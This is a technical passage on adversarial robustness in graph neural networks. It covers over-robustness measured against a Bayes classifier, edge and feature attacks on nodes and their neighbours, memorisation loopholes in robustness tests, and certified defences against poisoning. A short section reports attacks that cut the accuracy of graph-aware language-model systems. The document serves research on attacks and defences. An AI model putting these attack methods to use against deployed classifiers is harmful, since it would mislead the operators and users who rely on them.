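A perturbation can change the label, as long as the new label is certain. In the travelling salesperson problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Adding a city changes the best route, but Geisler and colleagues prove that the new route is easy to find if one pair of cities offers a shorter detour to the new city than any other pair, and those two cities are neighbours on the old route. The new best route then inserts the city between them. This lets the researchers test a model against the new answer without solving the altered problem from scratch.

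### False links and genuine evidence

One objection to using the Bayes classifier as the reference is that false links change the evidence about a node but not its true label. A biology paper is still about biology after false links are added, and a fraudster is still a fraudster. By this reasoning, a model that keeps answering "biology" or "fraudulent" is right, and calling it over-robust penalises it for a correct answer.

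The best reply is that the model's only input is the graph. Some physics papers in the block model naturally have four links to physics papers and three to biology papers. If such a paper also has the same features as the biology paper with three false citations, the model has to give both the same label. With the log-odds of −0.94 from the example, 72% of the papers that naturally look like this are about physics, so a model that always predicts "biology" here classifies the altered paper correctly but gets most of the genuine ones wrong.

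This reply assumes that forgeries are rare, because the Bayes classifier of the block model treats every link as genuine. Suppose instead that half of all accounts are fraudulent and half are legitimate, and that some fraudsters each add three links to legitimate accounts. With the same $p$ and $q$, about 0.6% of legitimate accounts naturally have four legitimate neighbours and three fraudulent ones. About 7.9% of fraudulent accounts start with one legitimate neighbour and three fraudulent ones, so adding three links gives them the same neighbourhood. If the feature term again favours the original class by 0.5, an account with this neighbourhood is more likely to be fraudulent than legitimate once about 3% of fraudsters add such links.

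A reference classifier that allows for attackers can therefore give a different answer from one that treats every link as genuine, even if only a few attackers are active. The objection is strongest in fraud detection, where the class is a fixed fact and attackers have a strong motive to forge links. There, the operator usually wants to keep the old answer, and an evaluation should keep the reference answer fixed too. The objection is weaker for citation networks if nearly all links are genuine, because unusual links are then mostly real evidence about a paper's topic.

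### Robustness and accuracy for a new node

The choice of reference also affects whether making a classifier more robust has to make it less accurate. Suggala and colleagues explain why many researchers believed it does. If two inputs lie within the allowed distance of each other but have different correct classes, a classifier that is right about both must change its answer between them. The older definition of robustness counts this change as a failure because it assumes the correct class is the same throughout the allowed distance.

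The biology paper at $K=1$ is an example of this conflict on a graph. When the perturbation budget is three edges, a model can still predict "biology" on the altered graph and pass the older test, or it can predict "physics" and be right more often on natural graphs that look the same.

Suggala and colleagues prove that for independent inputs, such as separate images, the conflict disappears if the reference is a Bayes classifier and only label-preserving changes count as adversarial. It also disappears under the older definition if no two inputs with different correct classes lie within the allowed distance of each other. The example violates this last condition once the budget reaches three edges.

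*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* proves a similar result for a node newly added to a graph, where the correct answer depends on other nodes. It looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$L(f)_v+\lambda\big[\lambda_1L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)_v+\lambda_2L^{\text{over}}(f,g)_v\big]$$

The first term is the probability that $f$ misclassifies the new node $v$. The terms in brackets are the probabilities that the perturbation set contains an adversarial example and an over-robust example for $v$. The weights $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ can be any numbers that are not negative. The theorem is that, whatever the weights, every model that minimises this sum is a Bayes classifier, so asking for robustness doesn't reduce the accuracy of the best model. It rests on these assumptions:

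- All classes in the training graph are known, the same random process adds one new node, and the attack comes after training.
- The reference classifier $g$ is a Bayes classifier.
- The set of models to choose from includes a Bayes classifier.
- Exact ties between the classes have probability zero.

The proof begins with the first term, which a Bayes classifier minimises because it has the lowest possible error. It also gives the same answers as $g$, so it changes its class exactly when $g$ does, and both robustness terms are zero. These terms can never be negative, because the attacker can always leave the graph unchanged. A model that disagrees with the Bayes classifier on more than a negligible share of graphs has a higher error, and its robustness terms cannot fall below zero to offset it.

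This argument holds only if the two classifiers agree on altered graphs as well as natural ones. In the block model, they agree if the attacker edits only the new node's links, because every combination of those links can also arise naturally.

The assumption about $g$ fails when the correct label is a fixed fact, as in fraud detection, because a Bayes classifier's answer still depends on the links. For independent inputs, Suggala and colleagues point out that the trade-off returns if the reference is not a Bayes classifier. The error term then pushes predictions towards the most probable class, the robustness term pushes them towards the reference's answer, and $\lambda$ determines which prevails.

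The assumption about the set of models may also fail. The Bayes classifier in the block model directly uses the known classes of the new node's neighbours, whereas a standard GNN receives only features and links at prediction time. The theorem does not establish whether common GNNs can represent a Bayes classifier.

Training may not find a perfectly accurate and robust model even where one exists. Geisler and colleagues show that there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness for problems such as satisfiability under sound perturbations, because each instance has a definite answer that an ideal solver would always give. Yet small changes easily fooled the neural solvers they tested.

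## How often small edge changes alter the correct label

In the synthetic graph with weak features, adding three links changed the biology paper's most probable class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* measured how often such small edits change the correct class across thousands of nodes, and how often models still predict the old class afterwards. Both were common on graphs where links help determine the class. The evidence comes mainly from synthetic graphs, because the researchers could calculate the correct class after an edit only on those graphs.

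### The experiment

The researchers used the Cora-like block model of 1,000 nodes, with eight values of the feature strength $K$ from 0.1, where features are almost useless, to 5. For each $K$, they drew ten training graphs. They then added a single new node to each graph, 1,000 separate times, for a total of 10,000 test nodes per value of $K$. The attacker could edit only the new node's links, and only after training.

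*EvA* explains that a model tested on its own training graph could reach perfect robustness by memorising the original graph. Its predictions would stay the same after every later edit, including edits that changed the correct class. Testing on new nodes prevents this.

The main attack, $\ell_2$-weak, links the new node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. For example, it would link a biology paper to physics papers whose wording resembles biology. In the block model, the evidence from a link depends only on the neighbour's class, so each of these links counts fully towards physics. But a GNN receives the neighbour's features, not its class, so the same link changes the GNN's output very little. The attack therefore changes the correct class with as few edge changes as any other attack, but affects most models' outputs less than a stronger attack would.

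### How many nodes change class

The next table gives the percentage of test nodes whose correct class, according to the Bayes classifier, changed after the attack.

| Links added | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree of the node | 60.0 | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
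| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At $K=1$, a single edge changed the correct class of about one node in eleven, and three edges changed it for nearly half. A model that kept the same prediction under up to three edge changes would be wrong on about 47% of these altered graphs.

The figure of 99.4% follows almost directly from the block model. Suppose a node starts with $k_s$ neighbours of its own class and $k_t$ of the other. After the attacker adds $k_s+k_t+2$ links to the other class, the node has $2k_t+2$ more neighbours in that class than in its own, a difference of at least two. Each neighbour shifts the log-odds by about 1.44, so the links favour the other class by at least 2.87. At $K=1$, the features outweigh that for fewer than one node in a hundred. At $K=5$, the feature term averages 12.5, and most nodes keep their class.

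With a budget equal to the node's degree, the other class ends up ahead by only $2k_t$ links. Nearly half of the nodes start with no neighbours from the other class ($k_t = 0$), so they end up with equal numbers of links to both classes, and their label depends on their features. This helps to explain why a degree-based budget changed fewer labels than a flat budget of four.

All these percentages are lower bounds because the researchers checked only one altered graph per node, and a different graph within the same budget might have changed the class of more nodes. The bounds are probably close for most nodes, since no other link edits change the Bayes classifier's answer in fewer steps.

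The percentages count nodes, not altered graphs. The figure of 46.8% means that, for nearly half of the nodes, the perturbation set contains at least one graph with a different correct class. The share of such graphs within the set can be smaller. For example, if the two classes are equally large and an attacker adds three links at random, all three lead to the other class only one time in eight.

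The choice of attack made little difference at $K=1$. Three random links to the other class changed the label of 46.4% of nodes, and three edits chosen by Nettack changed it for 43.6%. The attacks differed more at $K=0.1$, where Nettack changed the label of 35.7% of nodes and the $\ell_2$-weak attack changed it for 58.5%. Nettack chooses edits using a simplified model, which was not very accurate when features were this weak, so it sometimes added links within the node's own class.

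### Measuring over-robustness

To measure over-robustness, the researchers compared two counts for each node $v$. The first, $r_v(f)$, is the number of edge changes that the model $f$ withstands before its prediction changes, up to the budget. The second, $r_v(f,g)$, stops earlier if the reference classifier $g$ changes its answer first. They divided both counts by the node's degree $d_v$ and averaged over the set $V'$ of test nodes with at least one link:

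$$R(f)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{v\in V'}\frac{r_v(f)}{d_v},\qquad R(f,g)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{v\in V'}\frac{r_v(f,g)}{d_v},\qquad R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

$R^{\text{over}}$ is the share of a model's measured robustness that lies beyond the point where the correct class changes. For example, the correct class of the biology paper with four links at $K=1$ stays the same after two added links and changes at the third. If the budget is four and a model predicts biology throughout, the conventional count is 4 and the corrected count is 2. If every node were like this one, $R^{\text{over}}$ would be 50%.

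The following results are for $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to each node's degree. Label propagation spreads known classes along links. The last column shows results for a simple neural network that uses features and ignores all links.

| Attack | Graph convolutional network (GCN) | GCN with label propagation | Label propagation alone | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$-weak | 30.3% | 20.9% | 13.7% | 35.6% |
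| Random links to the other class | 29.2% | 20.0% | 13.4% | 35.0% |
| SGA | 16.9% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 36.4% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 26.4% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 1.9% | not tested | not tested |

SGA, like Nettack, chooses its edits using a simplified model. GR-BCD, a greedy variant of PR-BCD, instead uses the gradients of the attacked model.

Under the $\ell_2$-weak attack, nearly a third of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. The features-only network does not use links, so its over-robustness is the maximum this attack can reveal. The GCN's was only about five percentage points lower. The other five GNN designs in the study had similar results, between 29% and 32%.

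The figures are lower for stronger attacks because these attacks change the model's prediction sooner, often before the correct class changes. The same GCN can therefore be fragile against one sequence of edits and over-robust against another. $R^{\text{over}}$ depends on both the model and the attack, so a figure for one attack doesn't describe the model in general.

A model that fully resisted Nettack within this budget would behave on the altered graphs like the features-only network, which had an $R^{\text{over}}$ of 26.4%. Making a model more robust in the conventional sense can therefore make it wrong more often after the correct class has changed. The researchers ask which kind of robustness existing defences have improved, but they did not test those defences.

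### How known labels help

Unlike the Bayes classifier, a standard GNN makes no use of the known classes of a new node's neighbours. Label propagation does use them, in a simple way. It keeps a table $F$ with one row per node and one column per class, and repeats the update

$$F^{(t)}=\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y$$

where $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal. Each row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column of the node's known class, or only zeros if the class is unknown. At every step, a node takes in its neighbours' scores, scaled by degree, and the known labels enter again with weight $1-\alpha$. The predicted class is the one with the highest final score. To combine the method with a GNN, the researchers replaced the rows of zeros with the GNN's predicted probabilities.

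Suppose the biology paper has three biology neighbours and one physics neighbour, and the attacker adds three physics papers that read like biology. Six of its seven neighbours now have features that resemble those of biology papers, so a GNN is unlikely to change its prediction. However, four of the seven are known to be physics papers. If all neighbours have equal degrees, their labels favour physics, as does the Bayes classifier at $K=1$ with average features.

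Adding label propagation also made the GCN more accurate where features were weak. At $K=0.5$, its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 86.1%, compared with 90.3% for the Bayes classifier. The researchers report no negative effect on accuracy, but in their figures the combined model was about one percentage point less accurate than the GCN alone from $K=3$ upwards, where features were strong.

The remedy works only if links are good evidence of the class and the known labels are right. If a fraudster links to accounts that the platform has labelled as legitimate, label propagation becomes more likely to label the fraudster as legitimate too. This helps the attacker, because the fraudster's correct label has not changed.

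### When the ranking of models changes

Researchers who compare models mainly want to know which is more robust, and a measurement error that affected all models equally would not change their ranking. Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the conventional ranking mostly agreed with the corrected one. Where the rankings differed under Nettack, the models were close in robustness.

Under weak attacks, the correction could completely change the order of the methods. When the attacker added random links to the other class, label propagation seemed to be the least robust method at every $K$, by a wide margin. After correction, it was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5, because the conventional measure had penalised it for changing its prediction when the correct class changed. The rankings with and without the correction also differed under SGA, which is somewhat weaker than Nettack.

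Another score combines both kinds of robustness by taking the harmonic mean of $1-R^{\text{over}}$ and the share of the Bayes classifier's robustness that a model achieves. Depending on $K$, label propagation, the features-only network, or the two combined scored highest, and no plain GNN did. This score cannot replace accuracy, because the features-only network is barely better than guessing when $K$ is small.

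Evaluations on real graphs should use strong attacks adapted to the model under test. These attacks make the robustness ranking more likely to be right even without a reference classifier, although the evaluation may still overstate the amount of robustness.

### Evidence from Cora-ML

On real citation networks, the researchers could only count how many changes they could make before a prediction changed. In one experiment on Cora-ML, they trained a GCN on a mostly labelled graph and then added the test papers. For each correctly classified test paper, they chose another topic and added links to the most similar papers on that topic, one at a time, until the prediction changed or they had added 128 links.

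Most predictions withstood the addition of more links than the paper originally had, often several times as many. For papers with a single link, the median prediction withstood over ten changes. For each paper, the appendix plots for this kind of test use the topic against which the prediction withstood the most changes, so the figures describe a favourable case for the model.

Predictions were even more stable in the more common setting, with only 20 labelled training papers per topic. On each of four citation networks, the GCN's predictions for papers with one link stayed the same through more than 40 added links on average, again measured for the topic that needed the most links.

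Results on synthetic graphs suggest that the GCN on Cora-ML is over-robust. For $K$ up to 3, the correct class in those graphs changed, on average, after no more edits than the node's degree. A GCN at $K=1.5$ was already clearly over-robust, yet it withstood fewer changes than the GCN on Cora-ML. If Cora-ML resembles those graphs, a paper with one citation should not keep its class after gaining ten citations to papers on another topic.

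But without a reference classifier, nobody knows when the correct topic changes. In the earlier example with $K=5$, the biology paper's correct class stayed the same after ten added links. Cora-ML's text could be similarly informative for some papers. It probably isn't for most, since the GCN classified 87.1% of test papers correctly, whereas features alone give 99.3% accuracy on the synthetic graphs at $K=5$. This comparison is rough because Cora-ML has seven classes and the synthetic graphs have two.

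Adding label propagation sharply reduced the number of extremely robust predictions on Cora-ML and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that label propagation also reduces over-robustness on real graphs. The result is consistent with that, but on a real graph the drop could include some robustness worth keeping.

### Limits of the synthetic graphs

The two-class model understates how much evidence one link can provide when there are many classes. With two classes, each link adds about 1.44 to the log-odds. With seven equal classes, as in Cora, a paper's neighbours on other topics are split among six classes, and a link would add about 3.2. Features would then need to be more than twice as strong to outweigh a false link. But a paper would also start with a larger lead over any single rival topic, so an attacker might need more links to overturn it.

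The model also treats links as independent evidence. In a real citation network, a paper that cites one article often cites others from the same group, so three such citations may provide less evidence than three unrelated ones. Changing the most probable topic might then take more edits.

Unlike the block model, real networks also often have a few nodes with very many links. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on synthetic graphs whose degrees follow a power law, and over-robustness was about as common as in the block model. These graphs also let them use Nettack's degree test, which does not suit the block model. Enforcing the test made almost no difference to over-robustness, which is further evidence that preserving degrees doesn't preserve the correct class.

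The results also depend on homophily. In a heterophilic graph, linked nodes tend to differ in class, so $q$ is larger than $p$ and a link to the other class supports the node's original class. The $\ell_2$-weak attack would then make the correct label more certain. One could still calculate a Bayes classifier and attack by adding links within the class, but the percentages above would not apply.

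Research on heterophilic graphs has mostly examined how models fail. *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (2024) reports that effective attacks on homophilic graphs increase heterophily, while on heterophilic graphs, whether they increase or decrease it depends on node degrees. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) cites work that attributes the weakness of GCNs on heterophilic graphs mainly to a mismatch between the structures seen in training and those in the test graph. This mismatch could explain why a prediction changes, but it doesn't show whether the change was a mistake.

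*Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) also uses the block model for both types of graph, but its purpose is to rewire the test graph so that a fixed GNN classifies nodes better. If rewiring can help a model as well as harm it, the direction of the edits matters as much as their number.

### A later test with more attacks

The closest follow-up, *AHSG* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compares six attacks using the same type of synthetic graph and Bayes classifier. The paper's own attack, also called AHSG, is designed to fool a GCN without changing the correct class. It first mixes the GCN's internal vectors for nodes of the same class to find mixtures that cause wrong predictions. It then searches for edge changes that produce similar vectors. The idea is that nodes of one class share the information that determines the class, so a mixture of their vectors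 should retain it.

Setting $K=0.5$ made the reference classifier rely mainly on links. The last column gives the percentage of nodes that the Bayes classifier assigned to their true class both before and after the attack.

| Attack | GCN accuracy | Correct class preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 92.4 |
| Meta-Self | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| GradArgmax | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| PGD | 60.7 | 83.2 |
| EpoAtk | 59.7 | 77.4 |
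| GraD | 59.3 | 78.3 |
| AHSG | 58.6 | 90.3 |

The five older attacks changed the Bayes classifier's answer for 9 to 15% of all nodes. These attacks spread a budget over the whole graph, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for attacks on one node at a time. The figures still support the original finding that standard attacks often change the correct class.

GraD and AHSG lowered the GCN's accuracy by similar amounts, 13.1 and 13.8 points. GraD changed the correct class of 14.1% of nodes, which could in principle account for its whole effect, but AHSG changed the correct class of only 2.1%. Most of the accuracy lost under AHSG therefore can't be due to changed labels. Taken at face value, these results are good evidence that GNNs have genuine adversarial examples, in which the correct class stays the same, and that an attack can find many of them.

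Yuan and colleagues' results are tentative because they report one value per attack, with no error range, and tested only one feature strength. Their GCN was also 20 points less accurate than the Bayes classifier before any attack, so a better model might have lost less. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also reuses the synthetic graph generator to test proofs of robustness, so it is not a replication.

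### Graphs with text

In many recent studies, each node has a full text that a language model processes. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that features from language models preserved more information about the label than simpler features did, and linked this to greater robustness against edge changes. In the synthetic graphs, better features correspond to a larger $K$, at which the correct class survives more edits. Some of the extra robustness may therefore be justified, and a measurement of over-robustness would have to account for the stronger features.

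Accuracy alone can't show whether a model made a mistake or the correct label changed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) changed 10% of the edges in three citation networks, a limit they chose to keep the changes unnoticeable. They counted every departure from the original label as an error. On Cora, the accuracy of one system, LLaGA, fell from 89% to 44% when they attacked it after training. Another system, GraphPrompter, was less sensitive, which they attribute to text features that stay the same when edges change.

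*TrustGLM* (2025) found that models that depended more on text were more vulnerable to changes in the text, and that attacks of this kind succeeded against LLaGA up to 46.8% of the time on Cora. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) combined changes to text and links, and reported that its attack lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek language model on Cora by 76.3%.

For papers with abstracts, people could serve as a partial reference by checking whether a rewritten abstract still describes the same topic. But if they judged the topic from the text alone, they would treat every change to the citations as preserving the label, so they could not detect over-robustness to edges.

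## Dependence between nodes

In the experiments on over-robustness, the attacker edited the links of the node whose class the model had to predict. An attacker can also leave that node alone and edit the nodes around it. This can work if the model uses a node's neighbours to predict its class, but whether the model is right to use them depends on how the data were generated. Zügner and colleagues say in one sentence that the model does not treat instances independently and that the data are not independent draws, but either can be true without the other.

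### Dependence in the data and in the model

Two nodes are dependent in the data if information about one is evidence about the other. In the block model, a fair coin flip determines each paper's class, so if we ignore the links, one paper's class is no evidence about another's. But the links depend on the classes. Two papers share a link with probability 0.63% if their classes match and 0.15% if they differ, so a linked pair has the same class with probability $0.63/(0.63+0.15)$, or about 81%.

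Nodes are dependent in the model if the model uses the features of one node to compute the output for another. A neural network that uses only a paper's own words has no such dependence, even on a citation network whose links are good evidence about topics. After training, no edit to another paper can change its prediction for paper $a$. Ignoring the links makes it less accurate, as the block model with weak features showed.

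The reverse combination arises if both link probabilities are 0.4%. Links then don't depend on class, so a linked pair has the same class only half the time. A graph convolution still adds up the neighbours' features, so an attacker can shift a prediction by editing neighbours that provide no evidence about the node. Ignoring the links in such a graph would remove this danger without reducing accuracy, whereas on a citation network it would also remove much of the accuracy.

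### A path of three papers

A small example shows how far one paper's features can reach. Take the path $u$–$w$–$v$ and the linear two-layer model $\hat A\hat AXW$ that Zügner and colleagues use to search for attacks. Each paper also has a link to itself, so the degrees plus one are 2, 3 and 2. With rows and columns in the order $u$, $w$, $v$, the matrix is

$$\hat A=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac1{\sqrt6}&0\\[2pt]\tfrac1{\sqrt6}&\tfrac13&\tfrac1{\sqrt6}\\[2pt]0&\tfrac1{\sqrt6}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

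The entry for $u$ and $v$ is zero, so one layer carries nothing from $u$ to $v$. Two layers do, because each weight in $\hat A\hat A$ adds up all the two-step routes between a pair of papers:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{from } v:&\quad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac1{\sqrt6}\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt6}=\tfrac5{12}\approx0.42\\
\text{from } w:&\quad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt6}+\tfrac1{\sqrt6}\cdot\tfrac13\approx0.34\\
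\text{from } u:&\quad \tfrac1{\sqrt6}\cdot\tfrac1{\sqrt6}=\tfrac16\approx0.17
\end{aligned}$$

The features of $v$ can stay at $v$ in both layers or go to $w$ and back. The features of $w$ can move to $v in either layer, and the features of $u$ can reach $v$ only through $w$.

Suppose the learned weights $W$ turn each paper's words into one number, positive for biology and negative for physics, and the numbers are $+1$ for $v$, $-1$ for $w$ and $+1$ for $u$. The output for $v$ is $0.42-0.34+0.17\approx0.24$, so the model predicts biology. If an attacker rewrites $u$ until its number is $-1$, the output for $v$ becomes about $-0.09$ and the prediction changes to physics. The attacker does not change the words of $v$, the words of its only neighbour $w$, or any of the links.

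The effect of $u$ on $v$ depends on how many links $w$ has. If $u$ and $v$ have one link each and $w$ has $d_w$, the weight of $u$ in the output for $v$ is $1/(2(d_w+1))$. With $d_w=99$ this is 0.005, compared with about 0.26 for the features of $v$ itself, so a well-connected paper between $u$ and $v$ nearly blocks the attack.

For a classifier of independent images, the identity matrix would replace $\hat A$. The output for $v$ would then give weight 1 to $v$ and 0 to the others, so an attacker would have to change $v$ itself to affect it.

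### Attacks through neighbours

Zügner and colleagues tested how well an attacker can exploit these routes. They compared direct attacks, which edit the target itself, with influencer attacks, which here could edit only five nodes picked at random from the target's neighbourhood. Both had the same budget as before, two more changes than the target's degree, and they again retrained the model on each altered graph. As a baseline, they linked the target to random nodes of other classes. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly.

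| Graph | No attack | Direct attack | Random links at the target | Influencer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90 | 1 | 61 | 67 |
| Citeseer | 88 | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Political blogs | 93 | 6 | 36 | 86 |

Influencer attacks worked on the two citation networks, where the model lost more than 20 percentage points, but they did less damage than random links at the target itself. Access to the target therefore mattered more than carefully choosing edits elsewhere. Influencer attacks also required the attacker to see about 75% of the graph, whereas a direct attack still did considerable harm when the attacker had seen only 10%.

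The DeepWalk model, which learns a vector for each node from random walks along the links, correctly classified 63% of the targets in the political blog graph before the influencer attack and 91% after it. An attack should not improve accuracy, so the figures for that graph deserve some caution.

Before these experiments, it was unclear whether relations between nodes would stabilise predictions or spread errors. The results by degree give little support to the idea that they stabilise predictions under direct attack. Among targets with more than 100 links, the model classified all correctly before the attack and 5% afterwards. Among those with one to five links, the share classified correctly fell from 87.8% to 0.3%. The attacker was allowed more edits for targets with more links, so a large neighbourhood did not outnumber the edits. The weaker influencer attacks suggest that errors do spread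 between nodes, but weaken considerably as they spread.

### Degree and the reach of a feature change

If an attacker can change features but not links, the question is where in the graph to change them. As the section on budgets reported, the most damaging change to a whole graph gives each node a share in proportion to $\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is its degree. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* derives this for the linear model, with a budget $\gamma$ on the sum of the squared changes. The best attack is

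$$\Delta X^\star=\sqrt\gamma\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|}\;\mathbf w_1^\top$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1$ lists $\sqrt{d+1}$ for every node. The vector $\mathbf w_1$ is the combination of features to which the learned weights respond most strongly. The graph alone determines how the attack divides the change among nodes, and the weights alone determine which features it changes.

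The square root comes from a property of $\hat A$. Multiplying it by the list of square roots returns the same list:

$$\hat A\,\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde D\,\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1$$

A change in this pattern therefore passes through any number of layers without shrinking, and $\hat A$ cannot enlarge any other pattern. On the path $u$–$w$–$v$, the shares are in the ratio $\sqrt2:\sqrt3:\sqrt2$, so the middle paper gets about 43% of the squared budget and each end paper gets about 29%.

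An attacker who wants to change only the prediction for $v$ should instead divide the budget in proportion to the weights from the path calculation. These are 0.17 for $u$, 0.34 for $w$ and 0.42 for $v$, so $v$ gets about 55% of the squared budget, $w$ 36% and $u$ 9%. A high degree now reduces a neighbour's share, because a link to a well-connected paper has a smaller weight, whereas it increases a node's share when the target is the whole graph.

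This theory suggests that attacks through neighbours should be nearly as effective as direct ones when only features can change, since 0.34 is not far below 0.42. The paper's experiments support this. Changing five words at the target fooled a GCN on 23.0% of targets in Cora, and changing five words at its neighbours fooled it on 19.0%. On Citeseer, the figures were 19.5% and 15.5%. The large advantage of direct attacks in the 2018 experiments therefore probably came from adding links at the target, which bring in nodes that had no influence on it before.

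The formula is optimal only for the linear model and for features that can take any value. For graphs with binary word features, the attack has to round the formula's result to whole words, and the rounded version may not be optimal. The formula's two parts, the pattern over nodes and the combination of features, both seem to matter in practice. On graphs with continuous features, replacing either one with a random one made the attack four to five times less damaging.

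### Test nodes in the training graph

So far, the features of $u$ have affected the output for $v$ only through a model with fixed weights. In the transductive setting, where the test papers are already in the training graph, their features can also affect the weights. Suppose $u$ has a known label and $v$ is a test paper. The matrix $\hat A\hat A$ is symmetric, so the features of $v$ have a weight of 1/6 in the output for $u$. Training adjusts $W$ to fit that output to the label of $u$. If someone edits the words of $v$ before training, $W$ changes, which may change every prediction in the graph.

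Changing a test node is then also a poisoning attack, so Zügner and colleagues retrained the model for the results above. Their direct attacks fooled the GCN on almost every target whether or not they retrained it. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* points out that a features-only network, by contrast, does not use unlabelled nodes during training, so edits to them cannot change its weights.

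Günnemann calls poisoning the more natural choice for transductive learning, but considers any combination of learning setting and attack worth studying. Many researchers have combined transductive learning with evasion by training a model on the clean graph, letting the attacker alter the graph, and testing the model on the same nodes without retraining it.

### Perfect robustness by memory

In 2023, Gosch and colleagues worked out how the loophole mentioned earlier, memorising the training graph, can make a model look perfectly robust in such tests. Take any trained model $f$, and store a copy of the clean graph with it. Whenever the combined model $\tilde f$ receives an altered graph, it discards that graph and uses the copy:

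$$\tilde f(X',A')=f(X,A)\quad\text{for every }(X',A')\in B(X,A)$$

This model makes only the errors that $f$ makes on the clean graph, so an attack cannot lower its accuracy. Gosch and colleagues also prove that if $f$ has the lowest possible error on the clean graph, no model in the same family has a lower error under attack than $\tilde f$. Adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst graphs in the perturbation set, can therefore produce nothing better than a stored copy in this setting.

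A trained model can come close to $\tilde f$ by accident, although $\tilde f$ is not a serious defence. Earlier work on adversarial training for graphs usually included self-training. In self-training, a preliminary model predicts a class for every unlabelled node on the clean graph, and the final model then trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were known classes. Since the test nodes are among the unlabelled ones, the final model learns what the preliminary model predicted for them before any attack.

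Gosch and colleagues tested self-training and adversarial training separately and together on Cora, with attacks that changed 10% of the edges. Self-training alone produced most of the robustness that earlier work had credited to adversarial training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only a little, and adversarial training without self-training could make the model less robust.

They then trained their flexible model from the section on budgets, which learns its own weights for near and distant neighbours, using pseudo-labels and a training attacker with a budget equal to the number of edges. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks, while that of a GCN trained in the same way fell quickly. The flexible model had learned to behave like a features-only network and to reproduce the pseudo-label for each set of features it had seen. It did not need to store the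 graph, because the pseudo-labels already contained the clean predictions.

An inductive test removes this loophole by keeping the test nodes out of training and measuring the expected error on nodes that arrive later. The model could still restore memorized links between training nodes, but it has no pseudo-labels for the new nodes and no clean copy of their links, so it has to assess those links as given. A poisoning test also closes the loophole, since the model never has access to the clean graph.

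Gosch and colleagues also give a practical reason for preferring the inductive setting. Evasion attacks matter mainly where the data change naturally after training, because only then can an attacker hide malicious changes among ordinary ones. A model for such data also has to classify new nodes well. In inductive tests on Cora-ML, adversarial training still helped the flexible model, which lost about a quarter as much accuracy under attack as a model with standard training. At least some of the benefit therefore does not depend on memory.

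### Voting among separately trained models

A certificate against poisoning has to cover training as well as prediction, because each choice of altered data may lead to different weights.

One solution is to limit how many models a single change can reach. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, adapt a method from image classification that splits the training data into $k$ groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. To protect against changed edges, a fixed formula assigns each edge to a group according to the features of the two nodes it joins. Adding or deleting an edge then changes only one group and at most one vote. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the prediction is certain to survive $r$ changes as long as

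$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}2\right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class has a lower number and 0 otherwise, because lower-numbered classes win ties. Suppose 50 of 80 models vote for biology and 30 for physics. Switching ten votes from biology to physics would produce a tie, so the certificate covers ten changes if biology wins ties and nine if physics does.

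The original method assumed independent images, but the proof also works for dependent data as long as each edge's group doesn't depend on any other edge. Changing one edge then can't move other edges to different groups. The formula that assigns the groups meets this condition by using only node features, so the certificate holds only if the attacker leaves the features unchanged. The same method works for training labels, either alone or together with edges, and each group can use any kind of GNN.

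Dependence between nodes also causes a problem when a graph's edges are split into groups. A model that learns from edges needs enough of them, and citation networks have few. Splitting Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 50 groups leaves about 160 edges per group and an average degree of about 0.11. The GNNs then perform no better than networks that use only node features, which need no certificate against changed edges because they don't use edges.

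Dividing the training data into groups can also leave too few labels in each group. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training images, enough for 1,000 groups and a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels. In Cora-ML, even with 40% of the papers labelled, 281 groups would have about four labels each for seven classes. With only 80 groups, accuracy fell to around 40%, from about 79% for a single GCN.

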